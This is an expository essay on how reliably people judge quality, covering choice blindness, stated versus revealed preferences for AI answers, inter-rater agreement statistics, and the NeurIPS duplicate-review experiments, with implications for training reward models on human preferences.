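It is less clear whether beginners can learn the gist from labels alone. Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023), in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, gave 15 people with no medical training nine sessions of 720 mammograms each. After each image, they learned only whether it was normal or abnormal. Their average d-prime rose from 0.27 to 0.38, not a statistically significant gain, and fell to 0.26 about a week later. Nine people who had improved during training scored significantly higher on the test afterwards, but they had lost most of that gain by the final test.

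*Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* (DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues, 2023) reports much better results with 20 students and images of skin tissue. After about 45 minutes of training, the students scored 1.06 on half-second views, and 0.68 even on the images where they said they were guessing. Skin tissue may be easier, but the training also differed in a way that Horsey would think important. The program highlighted the diseased area after each diseased image, so these students, like Biederman and Shiffrar's novices, had help with where to look.

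A first impression is still much less accurate than a proper examination. In one comparison that Raat and colleagues cite, radiologists scored a d-prime of 1.0 when they saw chest X-rays for a fifth of a second and 2.5 when they could look freely. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023) concluded that first impressions are not reliable and that a radiologist who senses nothing wrong should keep searching.

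Software can now detect more in apparently normal mammograms than people can at a glance. RSNA's *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores Over Time* (2026) describes an AI system that gave women risk scores from their mammograms. Among women who developed cancer, the median score rose from 2.1 to 6.6 over the six years before diagnosis, while among the others it stayed between 1.8 and 2.2. One of the researchers, Dr. Lehman, called the signals behind these scores "invisible to the human eye", which is a slight exaggeration if they overlap with what Brennan's specialists were picking up.

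## Do people know why they prefer what they prefer?

Some chick sexers cannot explain their verdicts, but people choosing between two essays or two chatbot answers usually give reasons readily. If those reasons were accurate, an engineer could ask judges for their standard and write it down.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that the reasons people give for their choices are mostly guesses. Posing as consumer researchers, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality, and why. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. When asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

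Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation work out a sensible cause for their choice and report that, rather than observing the real cause. Their reports are therefore right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

In another experiment, they gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students whose copies lacked it saw it afterwards and predicted much the same effect. Those who had read the full version were therefore no better at judging how the description had affected them than those who were guessing.

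Nisbett and Wilson admitted that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They had also chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Critics objected that they never defined the mental processes people supposedly can't report, and that some of the statistical tests were unsuitable. A reanalysis of one related experiment found that people had some insight into their judgments. According to *Introspection illusion*, Wilson conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims went too far.

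The stockings are also an odd test, because no true answer about their quality was available. Position may have influenced shoppers by making the last pair seem better made. A shopper who said the last pair was better made would then have correctly reported how the stockings seemed, but missed why they seemed that way.

### Defending a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some rounds, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation. In three of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the one the person had rejected.

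People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. Counting people who mentioned something afterwards raises the figure to 26% at most. They were no better at noticing when the two faces looked very different. The researchers called this failure to notice choice blindness.

People were as confident and detailed in explaining choices they hadn't made as in explaining their real ones. Some praised a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others praised a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman, so they must have been remembering the face they had chosen. *Magic at the marketplace* (2010) reports a similar result with supermarket shoppers, who noticed no more than a third of swaps between two jams or two teas.

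*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tried the trick on 50 people comparing AI answers. Four times, each participant chose an answer and then saw the rejected one on the next page, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. One had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, this participant praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer himself a planet.

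The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one Wu draws, which is that the way researchers ask for preferences helps to create them and that this undermines training on human choices. Participants saw the swapped answer alone and had to compare it with their memory of an unfamiliar text. Some may have noticed the swap without objecting, since nine people who never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. In ordinary training, the system also records the choice before anyone asks for reasons.

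Choice blindness therefore shows that a convincing explanation is poor evidence that someone made a choice, but it doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary. However, there is some evidence that preferences are unstable. Wu cites an experiment in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced their later choices.

### Picking the winner with the sound off

People can also be wrong about which information will help them judge. In 2013, the psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay asked people to guess the winners of ten international music competitions from six-second clips of the three finalists. *When eyes outvote ears* (Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez, 2026) reviews Tsay's experiments. In one, 106 people with little experience of classical music picked the winner 52.5% of the time from silent video, but only 25.5% of the time from sound alone. Random guessing would give 33.3%. Professional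 musicians showed the same pattern, with 46.6% and 20.5%. But when Tsay offered people a bonus for correct guesses and let them choose the type of clip, 58.5% chose sound alone.

In *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018) repeated the test with nine of Tsay's ten sets of clips and found the same effect, but weaker. They then tried new clips, pairing winners first with runners-up and later with lower-ranked players. Vogt and colleagues ran their own test with violinists and, unlike Tsay, matched the music and camera angles within each set. The table shows how often people picked the winner. Tsay's results come from an experiment that also included video with sound.

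| Experiment | Chance | Silent video | Sound only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay, three finalists | 33.3% | 46.4% | 28.8% | 35.4% |
| Mehr and colleagues, Tsay's clips | 33.3% | 38.7% | 29.7% | 36.4% |
| Mehr and colleagues, winner and runner-up | 50% | 51.1% | 44.6% | 42.6% |
| Mehr and colleagues, winner and lower-ranked player | 50% | 45.2% | 68.4% | 63.6% |
| Vogt and colleagues, three violinists | 33.3% | 50.5% | 35.1% | 38.0% |

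Mehr and colleagues considered their second experiment a failure to replicate, because people did no better than chance with silent video. Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Sight vs. Sound Judgments of Music Performance Depend on Relative Performer Quality* (2023) and pointed out that people still did better with video than with sound. But the third experiment reversed the effect. When one player was clearly better, people could hear the difference but not see it.

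Chiba and colleagues then tested 155 people with clips of pianists and of players of the Tsugaru shamisen, a Japanese folk lute. For both instruments, sound became more useful relative to video when the gap in quality was larger. But video's advantage for closely matched players was clear only for the piano, and sound's advantage for unequal players was clear only for the shamisen. The effect is also less dependable for groups. Wilbiks and Yi (2022), in *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips*, reused clips of ensembles from a later study by Tsay, and their 96 participants did no better than chance with silent video.

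The results for video with sound count against Tsay's conclusion that people judge music mainly by sight. Those participants saw the same video as the silent-video group, but did about as badly as the people who only listened. They seem to have relied on the sound, as people say they do, and six seconds of it was little help in identifying which of three excellent musicians had won.

Silent video helped people match the jury's verdict, possibly because a performer's manner sways jurors who believe they are judging the sound. Better musicians may also move differently. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

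### Does explaining a preference spoil it?

Giving reasons may also make the judgment itself worse. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate strawberry jams and compared their preferences with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who simply rated the jams. JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making* explains that analysis likely drew their attention to noticeable but irrelevant features.

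In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons first, while others rated every attribute of every course, much as a grader scores work against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Both groups' choices were further from expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler thought that analysing reasons led people to use poor criteria, while rating every attribute made the courses seem more alike.

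This is fairly weak evidence against asking for reasons. The jam experiment was small, and a student who dislikes the experts' favourite jam isn't making a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a change of attitude doesn't show that thinking about reasons does harm, and they assume that people often form satisfactory preferences when left alone. There are also wider doubts about this kind of research. Dewey, in *Balancing the evidential scales for the mental unconscious*, reviews a 2023 book by Ben Newell and David Shanks, who argue that much of the evidence for unconscious influences on judgment fails to replicate.

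Researchers have tested a related effect, verbal overshadowing, on a much larger scale. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber's face, while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who described the face were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick the robber from a line-up.

In 2014, many laboratories repeated the experiment using a plan they had registered in advance. Describing the robber immediately after the video lowered correct identifications by only 4 percentage points, but describing him 20 minutes later lowered them by 16 points. The effect is real but depends heavily on timing. Because the robber was in every line-up, describing him may have made people more reluctant to pick anyone rather than making their memory worse.

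Recognizing a robber differs from judging an essay, and neither line of research shows that giving explanations generally makes people worse judges. It still seems sensible to record a judge's choice before asking for reasons, since this takes almost no extra effort.

### What people ask for and what they reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares what people say they want from AI answers with the answers they rate highly. It uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, in which 1,396 people first rated the importance of seven attributes, such as being factual, creative or safe. They then talked to AI models, usually in about six conversations. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 rated answers from 21 models.

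For each attribute, the researchers chose a proxy that a computer could measure in the text. For "factual and informative," for example, they counted numbers and capitalized words (except at the start of a sentence), and for safety they counted cautious phrases. They also measured five features that the survey hadn't asked about, including length, lists and refusals.

Length had the strongest link to ratings. Among answers to the same message, an increase of one standard deviation in length (a typical difference) went with 5.56 more points. The same increase in relevance to the message, the strongest proxy, went with 3.69 more points, while cautious phrases had almost no link to ratings. Together, the five features the survey left out explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven proxies did.

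If people reward what they say they want, those who say they care most about facts should most strongly favor answers that score highly on the factual proxy. Chen and colleagues found no clear sign of this pattern when they averaged over the seven attributes, which suggests that people don't know what they want.

But most of the proxies were poor measures of what people noticed. Answers with more numbers and capitalized words hardly seemed more factual to participants, whereas longer answers did. So Chen and colleagues also used the opinions of half the participants to work out how factual, creative or safe each model seemed, then looked at the other half's ratings.

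This time, people who said they cared more about an attribute did give relatively higher ratings to models that others had found strong in it. The average effect was 0.93 points, compared with 0.08 for the text proxies when the researchers analysed each measure separately. The effect disappeared when they deliberately paired priorities with the wrong attributes, so people weren't simply favouring models that seemed good at everything.

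Both results make sense if people know which qualities they value but not which features make an answer seem to have them. Someone who wants informative answers may reward long ones because they seem more informative, much as a shopper might choose the last stockings because they seem better made. But longer answers may actually be more informative, since half of the answers in the dataset had 57 words or fewer, which leaves little room for detail. The study can't separate these possibilities because it didn't vary length while keeping the content the same.

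The better match may also come partly from better measurement. The perceptions were averaged over many people, which makes them less noisy than a count of capitalized words. They also described whole models instead of individual answers, and models that seemed strong on one attribute usually seemed strong on the others.

People's reasons for particular choices followed the same pattern. Participants who said they chose an answer because it was factual usually rated it as factual too, but their reasons were only weakly related to the features the researchers measured. The agreement between reasons and ratings is less impressive than it looks, because participants gave both at the same time, after the conversation, in response to similarly worded questions.

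More specific comments were more revealing. People who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. This held even when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. The software that searched for these requests missed most of them. It found requests for shorter answers from only 7% of participants and for longer answers from 24%. Still, asking people directly about length seems more promising than asking how much they value helpfulness.

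People's stated priorities and written feedback did little to help predict their choices. A model that used the same weights for everyone ordered 65.8% of answer pairs correctly, and adding stated priorities brought no detectable improvement. Adding written feedback raised accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points, while a more flexible model with no personal information raised it by 1.11. People differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, but six conversations were too few to measure any one person's taste accurately.

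## How far do judges without criteria agree?

Engineers usually train one reward model on the pooled choices of many people, so it matters how far those people agree.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, how often two judges give the same verdict. It makes judges seem more consistent than they are, because two people flipping coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by setting chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1.

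When judges give scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC) to measure agreement. The ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than differences between judges or random error. If one judge's scores have reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that the average of k judges' scores will have reliability kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

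| Measure | Example | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two judges accept or reject 100 essays. Both accept 40, both reject 40, and they split on 20. | 80 ÷ 100 | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | The verdicts are the same. Each judge accepts half the essays, so chance alone would give 50% agreement. | (.80 − .50) ÷ (1 − .50) | .60 |
| Intraclass correlation | The scores have a variance of 10, and 3 of that comes from differences between essays. | 3 ÷ 10 | .30 |
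| Spearman-Brown | Four judges with a reliability of .30 score every essay, and we average their scores. | (4 × .30) ÷ (1 + 3 × .30) | .63 |

Averaging helps because one judge's errors partly cancel another's. The average score of ten judges like those in the table would have a reliability of .81, and with twenty judges it would be .90. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports much closer agreement among nine people who rated 300 AI answers, with an average correlation of .967 between pairs of raters. The formula predicts a reliability of .996 for their average score, which matches the paper's figure.

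Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the verdicts are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), two people checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0. Someone who accepts everything gives no evidence that they can spot a bad item.

Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are similar to kappa but work with more than two judges. On both, 0 again means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

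### Wine, essays and collages

Wine competitions offer a simple test of whether experts agree with themselves. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested 65 to 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four experts received 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges scored all three samples within one medal group. Another 10% sometimes rated the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than wines they liked.

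Differences of taste can't explain these results, because each judge was tasting the same wine.

Essay readers also disagree. In 1961, Paul Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton asked 53 readers, including English teachers, editors, lawyers and business executives, to sort 300 essays by college freshmen into nine grades. They gave the readers no criteria. Every essay received at least five different grades, and 101 received all nine. The typical correlation between two readers was .31, close to the figure for a single judge in the table. At that correlation, the average of four readers' grades would have a reliability of about .64.

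Markers agree much more closely when an answer is plainly right or wrong. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), three people marked students' answers in an exam on computer commands, and their scores had an intraclass correlation of .949, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The psychologist Teresa Amabile's consensual assessment technique, which she set out in 1982, treats a collage or poem as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. The judges know the field, receive no definition of creativity, and compare the pieces with each other instead of with an ideal. Panels using this method commonly reach a reliability of .70 or more.

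That figure describes the panel's average, not individual judges. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if a panel of ten has a reliability of .80, each judge alone has a reliability of only about .29. Amabile's judges may therefore disagree about as much as Diederich's readers did and still produce a dependable combined ranking.

### People comparing AI answers

In 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the people comparing its answers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. That same year, Anthropic reported that its researchers agreed with its crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) only about 63% of the time.

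AI has improved greatly since then, but judges don't agree any more often. *GDPval* (2025) had professionals compare pieces of work from their own occupations, such as documents and slides, without knowing which were by AI. They had 14 years of experience on average and spent over an hour on each comparison, but agreed only 71% of the time. This may be because two good pieces of work are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one.

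*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports almost the same figure. Three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long AI-written reports. They agreed on 71.4% of verdicts, a Fleiss' kappa of only .428. Kappa was highest for law and regulation (.503) and lowest for the arts (.348). All three experts made the same choice on 57.8% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random.

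A model trained on these choices can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, so 71.4% is not necessarily the practical upper limit that the paper takes it to be. Suppose that in every pair, 83% of experts favour one report. Two experts will then agree about 72% of the time, but a model that always picks the favoured report will match an expert's choice 83% of the time. The paper's limit is right only if, on every pair, experts either all agree or split evenly.

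Ties also make percent agreement hard to interpret. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compared AI-generated research ideas, two human judges gave the same verdict 44% of the time, but they preferred opposite ideas only 10% of the time. In the remaining cases, one judge preferred one idea and the other called the pair a tie.

Written criteria can remove nearly all disagreement. For *MKA* (2026), three people checked AI work on professional tasks against a list of pass/fail criteria, and any two of them gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. But checking work against a list is easier than judging how good it is. Two people can agree that a report contains a required figure and still disagree about whether the report is good.

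Experts often agree with each other more than non-experts do. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), AI models and graduates or students of leading creative-writing programmes wrote short passages in the styles of 50 well-known authors. Then 28 readers from such programmes and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages without knowing who wrote them.

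When the AI models worked from prompts alone, the trained readers' kappa for writing quality was .41, but the general readers' was .08, barely better than chance. The trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers leaned towards the AI's. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, and both groups preferred its writing. Kappa rose to .67 among the trained readers but only to .12 among the general readers.

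Even with a kappa of .08, the general readers' votes were useful, because there were enough of them to show a weak shared preference clearly. Pooling votes from both groups is a harder problem, because the resulting standard would depend on how many people the researchers recruited from each.

Crowdworkers also do worse than AI models at sorting texts into categories. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) used 20 texts from each of 14 research papers. Agreement with the research coders had an alpha of .199 for crowdworkers and .329 for AI models.

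A few results suggest that people agree more about content than about style. In a small test in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the agreement ratio was .779 for content, .641 for style and .400 for how useful a text was for copy-editing. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects figures from earlier research, including a kappa of .68 for checking factual claims, a median of .50 for rating readability, and less than .40 for spotting sarcasm.

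But *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found the opposite when people rated how similar two AI answers were. Alpha was .606 for similarity of form and only .329 for similarity of meaning. People seem to agree when they can check something easily, and formatting is sometimes the easiest thing to check. Anyone can see that two answers are both bulleted lists, but whether they make the same point depends on which differences a reader thinks are important.

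### Noise, taste and influence

Two judges may disagree because one made a random error, or because they want different things. Repeating a comparison with the same person helps tell the two causes apart.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one of the two answers used personal information about them. Ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better, but 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Switching to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent, so participants reversed their preferences less often than these figures might suggest. The sample is small, but it shows that people would still sometimes disagree even if they all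 had the same taste.

Judges can be inconsistent without being careless. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked for people in the PRISM dataset who had rated the same answer to the same message more than once. One person rated a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 out of 100 the first time and 54 the second. A reader could reasonably praise such an answer as balanced or mark it down as evasive, and may not have decided whether the balance or the evasiveness matters more.

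Other disagreements are stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, people who disagreed with each other about meaning were highly consistent with themselves when they rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order. Diederich and his colleagues also found a pattern in their readers' disagreements. The readers fell into five groups, each of which gave most weight to a different quality: ideas, spelling and grammar, organization, wording, or the writer's personality.

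Averaging judgments treats random error and stable differences in taste alike, although only the first is a mistake. If 60 people want short answers and 40 want long ones, a larger sample will show the majority's preference more precisely, but the other 40 will still want long answers.

A very reliable average can therefore come from judges who disagree a lot. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had people compare AI answers that contained advertisements placed in different ways. Their choices were repeatedly split into random halves, and the preferences calculated from each half had a reliability of .966 or higher. Single judges can be much less dependable. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 AI answers, and the alpha between each person's ratings and the average of the others' was only .320.

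Some researchers now collect enough ratings to study disagreement between judges. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports 31,250 human ratings and comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Several people judged each item because several answers may be equally good.

Another approach is to estimate how far to trust each judge. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, trained a reward model that also learns a number for every judge. The number is positive if the judge's choices fit the scores the model has learned. If the choices look random, the number is near zero and the model ignores them. If they consistently go the other way, the number is negative and the model reverses them. This worked well against simulated saboteurs, but it would be a bad way to treat a minority with different tastes, because reversing the choices of people who like short answers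 would turn them into votes for long ones.

Judges can also influence each other, which makes them agree more without making them any better. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) with a website called Music Lab. They let 14,341 people, most of them from a website for teenagers, listen to, rate and download 48 unknown songs. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, while others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song.

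The researchers divided this second group into eight "worlds", and people saw only the downloads from their own world. Every song started with zero downloads in each world. This let the researchers repeat the process eight times with the same songs and similar listeners.

In all eight worlds, popular songs got a larger share of downloads, and unpopular songs a smaller share, than they did among people who chose independently. Different worlds had different hits, although someone looking at only one world would have thought its listeners agreed strongly about which songs were good. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, which came 26th among independent listeners, first in one world and 40th in another.

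Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, where the website listed the songs by popularity instead of arranging them randomly in a grid. Quality, measured by popularity among the independent listeners, still had some effect, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. Because quality was defined this way, the experiment shows how far influence moved people from their own preferences, but not whether those preferences were right.

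Collecting judgments separately, as Amabile did, prevents this kind of influence. It doesn't stop judges from bringing the same habits with them.

### Agreement on the wrong thing

Low reliability limits validity. If quality could be measured exactly, the correlation between a judge's scores and true quality could not exceed the square root of the judge's reliability. The limit is about .55 for the single judge in the table and about .79 for the average of four judges.

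High reliability doesn't guarantee validity, however, because judges may all rely on the same surface feature, and averaging doesn't remove errors that they share. In the table, 3 of the 10 units of variance came from differences between essays. Suppose that 1 of those 3 reflects quality and the other 2 reflect length, and that length is unrelated to quality. With enough judges, the reliability of the average will approach 1, but its correlation with quality will never rise above .58.

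Researchers have detected an error that jurors in music competitions share. Finalists in the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Brussels play in a random order, yet in 2003 the economists Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours found that this order helped to predict the final ranking. Jurors may also favor performers with a commanding manner, which is one possible explanation of Tsay's results with silent video.

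Training can also give experts shared habits. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that general readers justified their choices by flow, organization and clarity, while experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives. The experts may have noticed more, but they had also attended similar programmes, whose advice changes with fashion. According to a literary historian cited in the paper, creative-writing programmes moved from "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. Two graduates of the same decade might agree closely just because they were taught the same advice.

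We can't tell from the choices alone which group is right. Hosseini and colleagues point out that their model would fit the data equally well if every score and every judge's trust value changed sign, which would make good items bad and reliable judges contrary. To choose between the two versions, they have to assume that most judges are reliable.

Visitors to modern art museums often say that a child could have painted the pictures. Hawley-Dolan and Winner (2011), in *Seeing the Mind Behind the Art*, showed people pairs of similar-looking abstract paintings, one by a recognized artist and the other by a child or an animal such as a chimpanzee or an elephant. They asked which painting people liked more and which was better. Who painted each picture is a matter of fact, so it can provide a check on these judgments that doesn't depend on taste.

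In *A child couldn't paint that*, Yong (2011) reports that 32 art students and 40 psychology students picked the professional's painting 60% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Both groups still favoured the professionals' paintings when the labels wrongly credited them to a child or a monkey. Art students liked the professional paintings more often than psychology students did, but the two groups were equally likely to judge them to be better.

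People were therefore responding to something in the pictures themselves, not just to the artist's reputation. It need not have been quality, because their preferences were checked only against who made each painting. They might, for example, have preferred the look of more expensive paint, if professionals used it.

Straffon, Perea‐García and colleagues (2025), in *Traces of Intentionality*, looked more closely at such cues. They used ten paintings by chimpanzees and ten by adults with no art training, so participants could not rely on fame or professional skill. In the first experiment, 68 people judged which species had made each painting and were right 69% of the time. Some saw the originals, in which the human painters had used water-based paint and the chimpanzees oils. The others saw versions with standardized colours and slightly blurred textures, and were less accurate but still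 better than chance.

In a second experiment, people rated, from 0 to 100, how far the artist had intended to create a work of art. Among the original paintings, those by humans scored about 9 points higher than those by chimpanzees. Standardizing the colours and blurring the texture raised the scores of the chimpanzees' paintings by about 14 points. That estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that changing a painting's colours and texture can affect people's judgments as much as whether a human or a chimpanzee painted it.

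## What happens when papers and grants are judged twice?

Scientists who review a paper usually have written guidance, but each decides alone how to weigh novelty against rigour. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent some papers to two separate committees to measure how much acceptance depends on who reviews a paper.

### Two committees in 2014

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first experiment, which the two ran as the conference's program chairs in 2014. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and divided the reviewers into two groups. Each group judged the chosen papers separately, and a paper got in if either group accepted it. Four papers dropped out, leaving 166.

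| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers, or 25.9%. Committee 1 accepted 25.9% and Committee 2 accepted 26.5%. If each had accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on (.259 × .735) + (.741 × .265) = 38.7% of them. Cohen's kappa is therefore about .33.

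The disagreement in the same table looks worse when only accepted papers are counted. Committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that Committee 1 accepted (49%), and Committee 1 rejected 22 of the 44 that Committee 2 accepted (50%). With a different committee, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. People argued about this figure, though the overall disagreement was close to the 20% and 25% that the two chairs had predicted before seeing the results. The estimate of one half is rough because each committee accepted so few papers. The share that a second committee would accept again could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 64%.

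The two committees' average scores for the papers correlated at .55. Cortes and Lawrence also used about 6,000 scores from the whole conference to split each score into the reviewers' shared opinion of the paper, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they removed harshness, the shared opinion had a variance of 1.28 and the reviewer's own opinion had a variance of 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation was subjective.

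They take the .55 as support for this estimate, since 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 1.27) = .50. But .50 is the expected correlation between two single reviewers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averages of three reviewers should correlate at about .75. A correlation of .55 between such averages implies a reliability of only .29 for one reviewer, close to the .31 for Diederich's essay readers. Reviewers on the same committee may agree more with each other than with outsiders, for instance because they discuss the paper, and this would make the shared part look too large.

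Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared the scores with how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was .05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was .22. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones. The first claim gives the reviewers too much credit, since .22 is a weak correlation. The second may be too harsh, because nearly all the accepted papers had high scores, and a correlation shrinks when one of the two measures hardly varies. Citations also depend on things other than quality, such as how easy a paper is to follow. Among accepted papers, the reviewers' confidence in their reviews (.25) predicted citations better than their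 scores did, possibly because clear papers make reviewers confident and also attract readers.

### The 2021 repeat

By 2021, NeurIPS received more than five times as many submissions, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become noisier. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, tested this by repeating the experiment with 882 papers. They gave each paper twice the usual number of reviewers, split the reviewers at random into two committees, and did not tell either committee that a second copy existed.

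Both committees accepted 99 papers, both rejected 462, and they split on 203. Authors withdrew the other 118 after seeing the first reviews. The committees therefore disagreed on 23.0% of all 882 papers, compared with 35.1% if they had chosen at random. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The amount of noise in the process had not noticeably changed.

Some analyses put the disagreement at 26.6% instead. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, explains that this figure (203 ÷ 764) leaves out the 118 withdrawn papers because no committee decided on them, while the lower figure includes all papers that reached the review stage. Huang also warns that 50.6% appears in the results for both 2014 and 2021 by coincidence. In 2014 it was the share of accepted papers that the other committee also accepted, but in 2021 it was the share that the other committee rejected.

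The committees disagreed much more about which papers were best. NeurIPS gives a few accepted papers a "spotlight" or a full talk, and the rest appear as posters. One set of committees chose 25 papers for spotlights and the other chose 23, but only three papers were chosen by both. In 26 cases, one committee recommended a spotlight and the other rejection.

Beygelzimer and colleagues worked out what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective. They could do this because the committees had marked some decisions they would be willing to change.

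| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Share the other committee would turn down | Same share by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only spotlights and talks | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| Without the posters committees were willing to drop | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| As actually recommended | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| With the rejected papers committees were willing to accept | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

Selecting fewer papers makes the list more arbitrary because a high score depends on both the paper's quality and luck with reviewers. Outstanding papers are rare, so the highest scores mostly go to good papers that happened to get enthusiastic reviewers. A second committee has different reviewers, so different papers get lucky. The overall disagreement rate doesn't show this arbitrariness. If the conference had accepted only spotlights and talks, the committees would have disagreed on about 5% of papers,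 because both would have rejected nearly every paper.

When choosing spotlights, the committees also considered how many people a paper would interest, which added to their disagreement. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, estimate from the 2021 results that about a quarter of these choices would have matched if the committees had taken the papers with the highest average scores. Only about 11% actually matched.

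Afterwards, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the senior reviewers the other committee's discussion and asked what had gone wrong. They got responses about 99 of the 203 disputed papers. Reviewers said the paper was a borderline case with no real disagreement in 48% of responses, and stood by the original decision in 45%. They thought the other committee had been right in only 7%. In some cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof.

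### Grant applications

Grant reviewers have a harder job in one respect, since they judge research that nobody has done yet. In an experiment published in 2018, researchers re-created the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers in either ratings or written critiques. Reviewers who listed similar numbers of strengths and weaknesses still gave different ratings.

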